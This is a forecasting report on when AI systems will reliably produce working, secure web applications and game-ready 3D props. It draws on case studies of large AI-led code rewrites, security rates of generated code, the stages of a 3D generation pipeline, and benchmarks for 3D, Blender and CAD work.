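The most impressive finished projects are rewrites, in which an existing program already does what the new one must do. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude.

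GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that this took about three and a half months and that one engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

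The Bun port covered almost 49,000 lines of the original code a day, far more than one person can read carefully, so most of the checking had to come from running the code.

The Decoder relays a similar account from the payments company Stripe, where Claude Fable 5 took one day to finish a migration that would have taken a team more than two months, in a codebase of 50 million lines. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions software migrations that its engineers could not otherwise have completed. These cases are strong evidence of capability, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed, because companies have more reason to publicise successes than failures.

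Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, tests similar work under controlled conditions. The AI must rebuild a whole program without access to its source code or the internet. It can run the original program on any input, read the documentation and study sample tests. The new program must produce exactly the same output on hundreds or thousands of test cases, about a third of which the AI has never seen.

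Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on one rare case in a little-used command, so the task still counts as unsolved under the benchmark's strict rule. The models' training data probably included many of the original programs, which may have helped. However, the models also rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed to rebuild others they seemed to have memorized.

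Epoch AI notes that in these tasks the old program, its documentation and the sample tests act as a precise specification. To find out how to handle an odd input, the agent can run the old program, thousands of times if necessary, without asking anyone. Any difference between how the two programs behave is an error that is easy to find. An existing test suite gives a port like Bun's the same kind of feedback. The supervising engineer can recognise when the agent is going wrong, and if the new version still isn't good enough, the firm can keep using the old one.

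A shop owner ordering her first web application has none of this. She asks for a way for customers to pay, but she probably doesn't specify what should happen when two people buy the last item at the same moment, or when the bank takes the money but its confirmation never reaches the shop. Burns and colleagues call natural language a "lossy medium" for such intentions, because unstated constraints disappear without a record when the request is turned into code. They also warn that generated code for distributed systems, which run on several computers at once, often lacks the controls that simultaneous operations need.

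Burns and colleagues recommend tools that ask users questions to bring out hidden assumptions. A vendor could also write a standard set of tests for online shops, since most of them need similar account and payment functions. The reference question allows this, and the tests would give the agent some of the feedback that makes rewrites easier. A product limited to a few common types of application could therefore reach 90% well before one that takes requests for any kind.

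### Security needs its own forecast

Even a complete set of functional tests would not show that a program is secure, because attackers use it in ways the request doesn't cover. In the experiment by Wu, Ge and colleagues from the first section, only about 28% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working code was secure.

The models that were better at coding were not much better at security. Even the model whose code worked most often produced working, secure code on no more than about a quarter of the tasks. A comparison of six models cannot show whether vulnerabilities are becoming rarer over time, but it does mean that a rising functional score is not evidence that they are. Experts at the workshop behind the report by Burns and colleagues did not measure rates, but they similarly judged that models often write code that works but falls short on security and reliability.

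For 90% of orders to pass both parts of the reference question, more than 90% have to pass each part. If 95% of applications had every required function, 94.7% of those would also have to be secure. A web application with accounts and payments can have serious security mistakes in several places, including the login page, password resets and access to other customers' records. If there were five such places and mistakes in them were independent, each would have to be secure 98.9% of the time.

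Security could still improve quickly. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, about a 13-fold increase in the odds of success. At the same pace, moving from 28% secure to 94.7%, a 46-fold increase in the odds, would take about a year. A program can score security tests that replay an attack, just as it can score functional tests, so developers can train models on both in much the same way. The secure share for ordinary orders should also start above 28%, because Wu, Ge and colleagues favoured hard cases.

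But a year is probably optimistic. Weak tests and some memorized solutions may have inflated the gains on SWE-bench Pro. Customers also notice missing features much more easily than missing security protections, so vendors have a stronger reason to fix the features first. Published security scores for successive models on the same private tasks would be among the most useful new evidence for the software forecast.

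### How far an order from a non-programmer is from 90%

*Vibe Code Bench* and *ViBench* are the functional tests closest to the reference question, because both test whole applications built from a description. As estimated in the first section, about 54% of Fable 5.2's applications, and probably somewhat more, would pass every functional test. If 28% of those were secure, about 15% of all its applications would be secure and pass every functional test.

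A vendor can improve on that by building security instructions into the product. A one-sentence instruction tested by Wu, Ge and colleagues raised the secure share of GPT-5.6 Sol's working code to about 52%, assuming that as much of the code worked as before. That raises the combined estimate for whole applications to 28%. The estimate is only a rough guide because it multiplies results from different models and kinds of task. Software built for ordinary orders could be much more secure than the code in these hard cases, or it could be less secure because a whole application has more places for flaws.

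If the buyer's fault reports led the agent to repair two thirds of the applications with missing or broken functions, the functional pass rate would rise from 54% to about 85%. The combined rate would still be only 44%, because she cannot report a security hole she doesn't know about. Even if every application functioned correctly, the combined rate would be just 52%. On these assumptions, better security would improve the forecast more than further gains in functional scores would.

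Many of the maintainers' other complaints, such as untidy code or missing tests, would not make an order fail. Problems arise later, for example when the owner wants a new delivery option after six months and an agent has to change code whose design nobody recorded. Burns and colleagues expect this loss of design reasoning to make software harder to maintain. METR says future agents may depend less on human standards for documentation and tidy code, but considers this somewhat unlikely. If maintenance stays difficult, AI products could pass the reference question while firms that need frequent changes still pay programmers.

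## How AI makes 3D content and where the output fails

A generated 3D object can look right in a picture and still be useless in a game, where the player may walk behind it, shine a torch on it or try to open it. *From Visual Synthesis to Interactive Worlds*, a survey by Wu and colleagues, supplied the standard for the 3D reference question. It follows objects through the steps of a studio's production process, each of which has its own typical fault.

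*AssetGen* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta that takes an object, such as a wooden chest with iron bands, most of the way from a picture to a game engine.

### From a picture to a shape

AssetGen starts from a single image, so an image generator must first turn a text prompt into an image. A separate model then cuts the object out of its background.

The picture shows the front of the chest, and the system has to guess the rest. Wang and colleagues report that these guesses can fail for rare kinds of object, unusual viewpoints and complex backs. They are generally more reliable for symmetric objects than for irregular chairs or objects with hidden mechanical parts. A chest is a fairly easy case, though the picture may give no clue about the hinges at the back.

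The shape generator works with a compressed description of the object, called a latent. Meta's team trained one network to compress 3D shapes into latents and another to rebuild the shapes from them. In AssetGen's first pass, a latent has 4,096 tokens of 64 numbers each. The second network turns the latent into a signed distance function, f(x), which gives the distance from any point x to the surface, with opposite signs inside and outside the object. The surface is the set of points where f(x) = 0.

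To make a new chest, a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using the picture as a guide. The first pass often misses fine detail, so a second pass ties 16,384 tokens to points on the rough shape and adds features such as rivets.

A signed distance function needs a clear inside and outside, so Meta's team prepared each training object by filling the surrounding space inward from its edges and treating whatever the filling didn't reach as solid. This turns a closed chest into a solid block. A generator trained on such shapes will probably make chests that look right when closed but have no hollow interior or separate lid.

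### From a shape to a usable mesh

The marching cubes algorithm turns the signed distance function into a mesh. It divides space into a grid with 512 cells along each side, finds the cells where the function changes sign, and places triangles there. The mesh has about a million faces, too many for real-time rendering, and some may be hidden inside the object.

AssetGen then merges neighbouring corners until the mesh reaches a target, which was 23,000 faces in Meta's comparisons with other systems. Merging two corners into one point v has a cost:

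E(v) = Σ (distance from v to plane i)²

The sum covers the planes of the faces around the two corners, and the program makes the merges with the smallest sums first. Merging two corners on a flat plank gives a sum of zero, while flattening the edge of an iron band gives a large one, so the planks lose most of their triangles and the bands keep theirs. The program also checks the mesh from 512 directions to find and remove hidden faces.

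The typical defect at this stage is that the mesh loses some of its original shape. In Meta's tests on 200 meshes, the average deviation from the dense original was more than four times as large at 5,000 faces as at 10,000.

Simplification reduces the number of polygons but doesn't arrange them well. Artists prefer four-sided polygons in continuous loops that follow the form, such as around the rim of the lid. They can select a whole loop to widen the rim, and loops around a character's knee let it bend cleanly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AssetGen does not enforce clean topology and that characters may need retopology, which means rebuilding the surface with better-arranged polygons.

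Some newer systems predict the polygons directly, one after another, much as a language model predicts words. The meshes these systems produce usually still lack texture maps, materials and skeletons, according to Wu and colleagues. Poor topology does less harm to a rigid object like a chest than to one that moves, like a dragon, but an artist who has to change the chest will still notice it.

### Colour, materials and light

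Before the system can paint the chest, it has to cut the surface into pieces and lay them flat, like unfolding a cardboard box. Artists call this UV unwrapping, after the letters for the flat image's two coordinates. If a piece stretches, the wood grain blurs. If two pieces overlap, a scratch painted on one side of the chest also appears on another. Seams can show where the pieces meet. Meta's faster unwrapping method cut this step from 4.7 seconds to 2.6, and evaluators could tell the results apart only by zooming in on the seams.

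A normal map then restores some of the detail that simplification removed. For each point on the surface, it stores the direction the dense mesh faced there, so the engine can shade a flat band as if it had rivets. On 50 objects reduced to 5,000 faces, these directions were wrong by 9.7 degrees on average and by about 50 degrees on the worst object. A normal map also leaves the outline unchanged, so the rivets disappear when the player looks along the band.

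A second diffusion model colours the chest by painting ten views of it: eight from around it, one from above and one from below. The program projects these onto the flat image, giving most weight to the front and back views. Where no view shows the surface, the program copies colours from the nearest painted parts, so the colour under an overhanging lid is a guess.

Game engines calculate how an object looks under the game's own lights, which requires separate maps of base colour, roughness and metal, known as physically based rendering (PBR) materials. The common defect in AI-generated materials is lighting painted into the base colour. If the original picture showed a chest lit from the left, the chest's right side stays dark even when the player holds a torch to it.

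Meta trained AssetGen to make a single colour image with soft shadows included, instead of PBR materials, so that phones could render its objects easily. That is reasonable for a phone game, but the 3D reference question requires materials without painted-in lighting. Artists could vote against an otherwise flawless AssetGen chest once they changed the light.

### Moving parts and export

A chest that opens needs a rig, which is a skeleton of invisible bones that the game can move. Skinning then decides how far each corner of the mesh follows each bone. In the usual method, a corner at position v moves to

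v′ = Σ wᵢTᵢv

where Tᵢ is the movement of bone i and the weights wᵢ add up to one. Every corner of a wooden lid should have a weight of one for the lid's bone and zero for the box. If automatic skinning gives mixed weights to the corners near the hinge, the wood bends like rubber. On characters, Wu and colleagues describe a similar fault, in which long skirts and coats twist like a candy wrapper when a joint turns far.

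AssetGen leaves rigging out, but other systems attempt it. Tripo AI's *The Teapot Test, Reimagined* (2026) describes a live demonstration at SIGGRAPH, a computer-graphics conference, where the company's system turned audience members' typed requests into textured, rigged objects within seconds. There were no second takes, so automatic rigging works at least some of the time. The article, which the company sponsored, also claims clean topology and no manual cleanup, but it gives no success rate.

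AssetGen exports the mesh, the UV layout, the normal map and the colour image. A game often needs more, such as a collision shape that stops the player from walking through the chest, values for mass and friction, and simpler versions of the mesh for distant views. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues found that no automated system produced these, so artists still made them by hand. They call the work of turning a good-looking shape into a usable object the "assetization bottleneck". An artist can quickly add a plain box as the chest's collision shape. But under the reference question, a chest that takes part in the game's physics would fail if it needed even that small repair.

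A fault in any one step makes the chest fail. If shape, mesh extraction, polygon reduction, unwrapping, materials and export are treated as six steps with independent faults, each step would have to succeed 98.3% of the time for 90% of chests to pass. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, only 74% of chests would pass. Faults tend to cluster in the same chests, as they do in software tests, so the success rate needed at each step is somewhat lower than 98.3%.

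### Why good topology is hard to learn

Wu and colleagues trace many of these defects to four gaps in the data and tests available to developers. The first is a lack of training data labelled for good topology. The largest public collection, Objaverse-XL, has 10.2 million objects, mostly gathered from the web and very uneven in quality. No large collection marks which meshes have well-placed loops or sensible polygon density. A model trained on one therefore learns from well-built and badly built meshes as if they were equally good examples.

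Private data can be cleaner, but cleaning doesn't add the missing labels. Meta's team discarded more than half of its licensed collection, including duplicates, scans and upside-down objects. In the last round of filtering, an AI model scored the remaining objects on geometric fidelity and texture quality, but not on how their polygons were arranged.

Data on materials is also scarce. Only five of the datasets in the survey have complete PBR maps. The two that consist of single objects have about 1,000 and 8,000 items, each less than a thousandth the size of Objaverse-XL.

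The third gap is consistency between objects, characters and scenes. Researchers built separate datasets for each, with different scales and coordinate systems, so models have few examples of a chest, a knight and a castle that belong together. This will hold back studios more than it affects the reference question, where each prop is judged by itself. The survey's last gap is the lack of a standard test for whether an object works in a game engine.

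Developers can make progress on topology without labelled data. A program can count holes, overlapping UV pieces and four-sided polygons, and developers can reward a model for good results, as they do when generated code passes its tests. A program can't as easily check whether edge loops run where an artist would put them, but artists can compare pairs of meshes and pick the better one. DeepMesh and Mesh-RFT, two systems in the survey, already train on such preferences. A company willing to pay for enough comparisons could improve topology quickly, so forecasters shouldn't treat the missing labels as a long-term barrier.

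### How AssetGen compares with its rivals

AssetGen's clearest advantage is speed. It takes about 30 seconds on three high-end graphics processors, and a simpler version takes 14 seconds. Four commercial systems took between 100 and 180 seconds on their own websites, though those times may include waiting in a queue. AssetGen's speed lets users retry quickly, but only the first result counts for the reference question.

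Wang and colleagues built AssetBench, a set of 101 objects reviewed by technical artists, to measure quality. They gave each generator a picture of an object and compared the result with the original. They also tested 100 characters and had people rate 195 objects made from pictures that artists had chosen. The raters could rotate each object and inspect its mesh and UV layout, but they didn't know which system had made it.

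| Measure | AssetGen | Best rival tested |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the original's volume (AssetBench) | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Match to details in the picture (AssetBench) | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Characters' faces from the front | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Characters' faces from the side | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Characters' fingers | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Human rating of geometry, out of 5 | 2.96 | 2.86 |
| Human rating of texture, out of 5 | 2.68 | 2.58 |

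AssetGen reproduces the picture better than its rivals, but one of them, which the team calls Commercial Model B, makes more accurate shapes and much better hands. The human ratings left out that model and compared AssetGen with only one outside rival, Commercial Model A, so they don't show that AssetGen was the best system available, even in May.

The low ratings matter more for the forecast than the ranking does. Suppose an artist would accept an object only if its texture scored at least 4. Since no object can score below 1, an average of 2.68 means that at most (2.68 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 56%, of the objects could have reached 4. The share was probably much smaller, because reaching 56% would require all the remaining objects to score 1.

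The 195 objects included characters and buildings, which are harder to generate than crates and lamps. With a cutoff of 3, the share could be as high as 84%. The newest systems may also be better. But the ratings don't support the idea that generators were close to 90% in the spring of 2026.

### Writing the object as code

A language model can also write a program that builds the chest, such as a Python script for Blender, a free 3D editor. The script might make a box 90 cm wide, add a lid as a separate part and put a hinge along the back edge. An artist who wants a wider chest can change one number and run the script again.

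Computer-aided design (CAD) programs, which engineers use to design manufactured parts, store objects in a similar way. A bracket might be stored as a rectangle drawn to size, extended into a block and drilled with a 6 mm hole. The hole's exact size matters because a bolt has to fit. A generator working from a photograph usually can't determine whether the hole is 6 mm or 8 mm wide, while code can use the size given in the request.

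Wu and colleagues describe several systems that build 3D scenes by writing scripts. SceneCraft turns a description into a Blender script, checks rendered images of the scene and corrects spatial mistakes. UnrealLLM does similar work with Unreal Engine's own tools. People can read such scripts, compare versions and revise one part without regenerating the whole scene.

The main weakness is spatial precision. The lid may float above the box, or the bands may cut through the planks, because the model wrote coordinates that don't fit together. A program can catch many of these errors by checking whether parts overlap or leave gaps. Painted-in light and tangled polygons should be less common than with a shape generator, since the script can use Blender's own materials and tidy basic shapes.

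The product can run several rounds of checking before it delivers its first result, which should help with errors such as floating lids. Detail is likely to be the harder problem. A few lines of code can describe a plank, but a lion carved on a lid would need a very long script. Generating objects from code therefore suits crates and shelves better than ornate furniture.

Generating 3D content with scripts could also benefit from rapid progress in coding, because the same models write the scripts. But METR's time horizons are a poor guide to when this method will succeed, because a script that models a chest is short and much of the difficulty lies in judging whether the chest looks right.

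Many studios already fill scenes with objects from libraries, and some of the systems in the survey use language models to choose and place the objects. A product that met a request for a chest with one made by an artist could easily pass the artists' test, but it shouldn't count under the reference question because the chest would not be AI-generated.

### Generating a whole world

World models generate environments that users can explore. The best known is Google DeepMind's Genie, which turns a text or image prompt into video that responds to the user's controls. Wu and colleagues note that video-based models of this kind have no explicit 3D structure, such as a mesh, so nobody can take out one object and edit it.

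*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the latest version of Genie on 27 October, with sound and more advanced physics. Eligible subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan got access on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026).

*谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网, reports that a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, helps Google's world model Genie 4 plan what happens next in a scene. If a stove catches fire, for example, smoke should appear and the sprinklers should start. Citing *The Verge*, the article also reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene coherent for up to two minutes, twice as long as the public version of Genie 3.

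*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and visual details can drift over time. For example, a player might turn a corner in a castle and come back to find an extra tower. An object from a shape generator may be badly built, but it stays the same once made, while an object in Genie may look better but change when the player turns away.

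Genie cannot satisfy the 3D reference question because it doesn't produce a file that the artists can import. It could still reduce the need for props if people began to play games made entirely of generated video. But a two-hour game would have to stay coherent for 60 times as long as Genie 4's limit, which would take about six doublings. One doubling between two versions is too little evidence to predict when the limit will reach two hours.

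World Labs' *Marble* (2025) describes the company's tool of the same name, which makes 3D worlds from text, images, video or rough 3D layouts. Users can export these worlds as videos, meshes or Gaussian splats. Gaussian splats are clouds of soft, coloured blobs that together look like solid objects. Computers can draw them quickly, but the splats have no polygons for an artist to edit and no firm surface for a player to bump into.

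World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced a newer model in September as the basis for future versions of Marble. The model can produce both image frames and explicit 3D output from one or more pictures. The company released it on 12 November. World Labs also offers a connection to Blender and a tool that converts splats into meshes for games.

Even after conversion, the chest may be joined to the floor, with the room's lighting painted into its surface. An artist would have to cut the chest out, fill in its missing underside and rebuild its materials. Marble therefore looks more useful for backgrounds than for the separate props in the reference question.

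World models could also increase the demand for props. Wu and colleagues expect future systems to use structured 3D objects for the physical world and AI-generated images for its appearance. Such systems would still need props with moving parts, such as a chest with a lid that opens. Tripo AI is developing a system of this kind called Project Eden, which keeps a record of the world separate from the images, so that a door opened ten minutes ago stays open.

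## How progress in 3D generation is measured

METR could draw a trend line for software because each task comes with a program that scores the result, and old and new models attempted the same tasks. No 3D generator has a comparable record. A request for a wooden chest has thousands of acceptable answers, and whether one works in a game depends partly on things a picture doesn't show. Developers have mostly measured what is easy to compute or vote on, each with their own set of objects. Results from 2024 and 2026 seldom come from the same test, so they usually can't be plotted on the same trend line.

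### Scores from pictures

The usual automatic scores come from image generation. A tester renders the object from several sides, and a neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between the list for a picture and the list for the text prompt. It is high when the picture matches the words. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a whole collection of renderings with a collection of reference images. If the two sets of lists have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

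FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

and a lower figure is better. A low FID means that a generator's chests, taken together, resemble the reference images. It says nothing about any single chest.

Both scores depend only on appearance. In their survey of 3D generation, Wu and colleagues note that neither reflects broken topology, texture seams, inaccurate materials or failure to import into an engine. CLIP similarity is a weak guide even to appearance. In *Hi3DEval*, Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues tested it on 1,000 pairs of generated objects that people had already compared. It picked the object people preferred 56% to 64% of the time, depending on which quality they were judging, compared with 50% for random guessing.

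Comparing a generated model with the real object is more informative, though an average can hide faults. In *Evaluating Generative AI for Museum Artifacts Documentation*, Farella, Rigon and colleagues had three generators rebuild eight objects from one photograph each, then measured how far each surface lay from an accurate survey of the original. Meta's SAM3D had a low mean error on a ceramic vessel but very large deviations in places. The distances are signed, so a 5 mm bulge and a 5 mm dent cancel out in the mean. An average over the successful objects would also leave out a prehistoric saw made of wood and flint, for which no generator produced a valid model.

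### Head-to-head votes

*3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) describes a public website where people choose between two anonymous objects made from the same picture. Voters can rotate the objects and switch to a wireframe view, which shows the polygon edges, but the site gives them little guidance on what to judge. By the end of May 2025, 8,096 people had cast 123,243 votes on 19 models.

The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, the system chess players use. The expected chance that model A beats model B is

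1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings.

Voters tended to favour visually striking objects. The TRELLIS model can produce either meshes or Gaussian splats, and its splats rated 78 points higher than its meshes, which corresponds to winning 61% of the time. The top-rated system also produced splats and won 83% of its votes. All of these splats would fail the 3D reference question because they contain no mesh.

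Better topology could even lower a rating. InstantMesh scored 1,278 points by itself but 1,016 when a second program rebuilt its surfaces with fewer, better-arranged polygons. At that gap, voters would prefer the original about 82% of the time. Some may have had good reason to, since the rebuilt objects mostly had under 1,000 polygons and had probably lost some of their shape.

Even a vote among technical artists could not show by itself when models reach the threshold. The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model would change no prediction. *3DCodeBench* (2026), which runs an arena for models that write Blender scripts, resets the average rating to 1,000 each time it recalculates, so the table would look the same if every model improved equally. Suppose one generator's chairs each need 20 minutes of repair and another's need an hour. The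 better generator could win every comparison and still have a pass rate of zero under the reference question.

An arena can collect some information about absolute quality. *3DGen-Bench* (2025) lets visitors answer "Both bad", and the share of such answers on a fixed set of prompts would give a rough trend over the years. But its visitors watch videos of the objects, so they can't tell whether an artist would have to rebuild the polygons. An arena could also include artists' work anonymously as a permanent opponent. A generator that won half of those comparisons would at least have matched the artists on appearance.

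### Grades

Grades have a fixed scale, so they can show whether all generators are improving. Zhang and colleagues gave 510 prompts to each of 30 generators, producing 15,300 objects. A group of AI models graded a sample of the objects on shape, detail, texture, how well the texture fit the shape, and how well the object matched the prompt. This cost about $0.15 per object. The team then trained automatic graders on the results. When comparing pairs of objects, the automatic graders agreed with people's preferences 70% to 77% of the time.

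The graders also score parts separately, which helps them find errors such as an extra limb on a cat. They judge materials under several kinds of light, which makes a shadow painted into the surface easier to detect than in one picture. None of the grades covers polygon arrangement, overlapping texture pieces or import into an engine. The team also didn't establish what grade an object needs for a studio to accept it. A steady rise from 3 to 4 out of 5 would be progress, but a forecaster would need a second study linking grades to acceptance to predict when studios will use generated objects.

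### Inspecting the object itself

A program can count some defects from the file itself. *SceneCode* (2026) counts non-manifold edges (typically edges shared by three or more faces), faces, separate pieces in the texture layout, and how many of the expected material maps are present. These counts catch faults that don't show in pictures, but they don't establish quality. A colour map with a shadow painted into it still counts as present, and a plain cube could pass every check even if the request was for a lamp.

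Defects that a program can count are also the most likely to disappear soon. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *MeshRepair* that generated meshes commonly have holes, stray faces and duplicated faces. They trained a model to delete and add faces until the mesh resembles one made by an artist.

In *Is This 3D Asset Usable?*, Zawar and Kim (2026) tried to automate the judgement of whether a 3D object is fit for use. 3D researchers sorted 1,234 objects from TexVerse, a large online collection, into 866 to keep and 368 to reject for faults in geometry, texture layout, materials or import. Their program renders each object from four angles as it normally looks, as a wireframe, and as a wireframe with the texture seams marked. An existing image network summarises the pictures, and a simple statistical model for each kind of picture estimates whether the object is worth keeping.

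| Views used | Bad objects caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal appearance only | 66% | 71% |
| Wireframe only | 78% | 80% |
| Wireframe with texture seams | 86% | 85% |
| Best combination, tuned separately | 88% | 86% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on good and bad objects. With normal views alone, the program let through a third of the bad ones. An older quality scorer that uses only colour pictures gave one object its top grade, "Superior", but the object's wireframe showed disconnected flat fragments. An artist who tried to move or reshape it would have no continuous surface to work on.

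The 30% rejection rate is not an estimate for generators, because the objects came from a repository and not from a fixed set of requests. The program could still track a generator's progress cheaply if testers corrected for its errors. It accepts 84.4% of good objects and 11.7% of bad ones. If it accepts a share a of a generator's output, the true usable share p is about

p = (a − 0.117) / 0.727

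A generator at 90% would therefore show an acceptance rate of 77%. The correction assumes that the error rates are the same for generated objects as for downloaded ones, an assumption that Zawar and Kim did not test. The correction would also stop working if developers trained their generators to satisfy the program.

### What the Blender and CAD tests show

*3DCodeEdit* (2026) provides something close to a trend line for models that build objects by writing code. It tests 44 models, released between November 2024 and October 2026, on the same 312 edits. Each model receives a Blender program and an instruction, such as turning an armchair into a rocking chair, and returns a new program without seeing the result. A second AI uses a checklist to compare pictures of the old and new objects from six sides, and the edit succeeds only if every item passes.

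The best success rate rose from 9.0% in November 2024 to 40.1% in March 2026 and 67.6% in September 2026. The odds of success increased sevenfold in the first 16 months and threefold in the next six. They must increase by another factor of 4.3 for the success rate to reach 90%. If the logarithm of the odds keeps rising linearly, that will happen in late April 2027 at the recent pace, or in September 2027 at the earlier one.

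A product could become reliable enough for mainstream use sooner by checking its own work. When a separate AI reviewer described how the pictures differed from the request, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose from 64.7% to 85.6% after up to eight rounds of revision. The reviewer had no access to the benchmark's checklist, so a vendor could build the same review loop into its product.

These dates are less certain than they look. The 312 edits involve only 13 source programs, and none of the models released in the five weeks after the September record beat it. The AI that checks the pictures agreed with a person on 90.4% of checklist items. With nearly five items per edit, wrongly failing even 2% of correct items would limit a perfect model's score to about 91%. The biggest limitation is that the checklist covers only what is visible in the pictures, so an edited chair could pass with overlapping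 texture pieces or no texture layout.

*BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 223 larger tasks, such as product displays and room designs, and lets them inspect and revise their work. Half of the score is for meeting written criteria and half for visual quality. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 79.9, but met every criterion on only 42.2% of tasks. A forecaster who read the average as a success rate would expect reliable 3D generation much too soon.

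Engineering parts are a stricter test because dimensions have to be exact. Chen, Xia and Mao (2026), in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, who work for a CAD company, scored 100 tasks in FreeCAD, a free design program. Each result receives a score g for its shape and s for its dimensions, both between 0 and 1. For tasks with a single output, the combined score is

r = 2gs / (g + s)

On one forked connector, Claude Fable 5.1 got all 44 named dimensions right but scored only 0.265 for shape, which gave it an overall score of 0.42. The scoring may sometimes be too harsh because it compares each part with a single reference model, so a valid alternative can lose marks.

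| Test | Older model | Newer model | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *3DCodeEdit*, edits meeting every item | GPT-5.4: 40.1% | GPT-6 Astra: 67.6% | 6 months |
| Fang and colleagues, average score | GPT-5.6 Sol: 67.7 | GPT-6 Astra: 79.9 | 8 weeks |
| Chen and colleagues, part from a drawing | Claude Opus 5: 62.6% | Claude Opus 5.5: 84.7% | 2 months |
| Chen and colleagues, part from text | Claude Opus 5: 49.5% | Claude Opus 5.5: 50.9% | 2 months |
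| Chen and colleagues, part from text, then an edit | Claude Opus 5: 36.5% | Claude Opus 5.5: 39.7% | 2 months |

The CAD figures are averages that include partial credit. Opus 5.5 scored 10.2 points higher than Opus 5 (interval 5.2 to 15.1), but almost all of the gain came from tasks involving engineering drawings. Scores barely improved for building a part from a written description, which is closest to how a customer would order one. On 85 of the 100 tasks, none of the 13 systems tested produced a perfect result.

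The evidence therefore suggests that AI is improving quickly at making visible changes to Blender objects, with the odds of success roughly tripling in six months. Text-to-CAD scores were nearly flat over two months, but that is too short a period to extrapolate from.

Newer releases have not always scored higher. In *VibePrevisBench* (2026), which tests animated Blender scenes, GPT-6 Astra scored 77.7 and the later GPT-6.1 Sol scored 76.1. Choosing the best result from 11 agents on every task would raise the score only to 80.6, so a customer would gain little by ordering from several vendors.

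None of these figures apply to generators that turn a picture directly into a mesh. Those systems use different methods and have different faults, so using the Blender trend to forecast their progress would be guesswork.

### A test that could date the threshold

Forecasting a date for props requires measuring directly, over time, how often generated props are accepted. Testers could write 400 requests for ordinary props and keep them private so that developers can't train on them. Every three months, they would send the same requests to each generator on sale and have three technical artists judge the results by the rules of the reference question. Another artist would then repair each rejected object until it passed and record how many minutes the repair took.

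Repair time would show progress long before the pass rate did. A generator would be far more useful to a studio if its typical chair needed ten minutes of work instead of an hour, though its pass rate might still be 0%. The testers would have to publish the full spread of repair times as well as the median, because a generator with a median of five minutes could still have no passes.

Measurements of time saved also have to cover all the work. If a generator produces the first version of a street scene in four hours instead of twelve, but artists then spend nine hours thinning out the meshes and rebuilding the texture layouts, the studio has lost an hour. Surveys are weak evidence on this because they rely on what people remember or expect. *Generating Human-AI Collaborative Design Sequence for 3D Assets via Differentiable Operation Graph* (2025) surveyed 407 professionals who work in 3D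 and found that more than 72% saw no time saved compared with modelling by hand. Over 75% said they could fit results from the paper's own method into a project in less than half an hour. The respondents were not timed, and the tools they knew are now more than a year old.

Two controls would make the series easier to interpret. Mixing in unlabeled props made by artists would show how strict the judges are, as human-written changes did in METR's study of maintainers. Having the judges assess the same saved results from an old generator again each round would show whether their standards had drifted.

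With 400 props and a pass rate near 60%, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so a gain of five points in one quarter could be noise, but a gain of 20 points over a year could not. If each artist spends five minutes judging an object and repairs average 20 minutes, a round takes at most about 230 hours of artists' time per generator, so cost is probably not what has prevented such a test. Time is a bigger constraint for anyone forecasting now, because testing that began in January 2027 would not produce its fourth set of results until October, after both dates at which the Blender trend reaches 90%.

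## Complete freelance projects as a test of both

For a year, the Remote Labor Index (RLI) has tested AI agents on projects that freelancers have already completed, including web applications and 3D models. Human judges compare the AI's finished work with the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI developed the benchmark. Its main figure is the automation rate, the share of projects in which the judges find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

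### How the projects were chosen and judged

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* mostly from past jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through the site, and bought samples of their old work for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of review, and with some work from outside Upwork, they had 240 projects. Each contains the brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's result. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large jobs raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

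The team excluded work that needs physical labour, contact with the client or a long wait for results. They also excluded back-end development, the part of an application that runs on a server, because judges can't easily evaluate it through a web page. Customer accounts and payments depend on the back end, so even a very high RLI score would leave much of the software reference question unanswered.

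The 3D projects are closer to the reference question, though often larger. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, describes one that asks for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. The project took the freelancer 60 hours. The judges see such files in a web viewer, so they may miss faults that appear only in a game engine.

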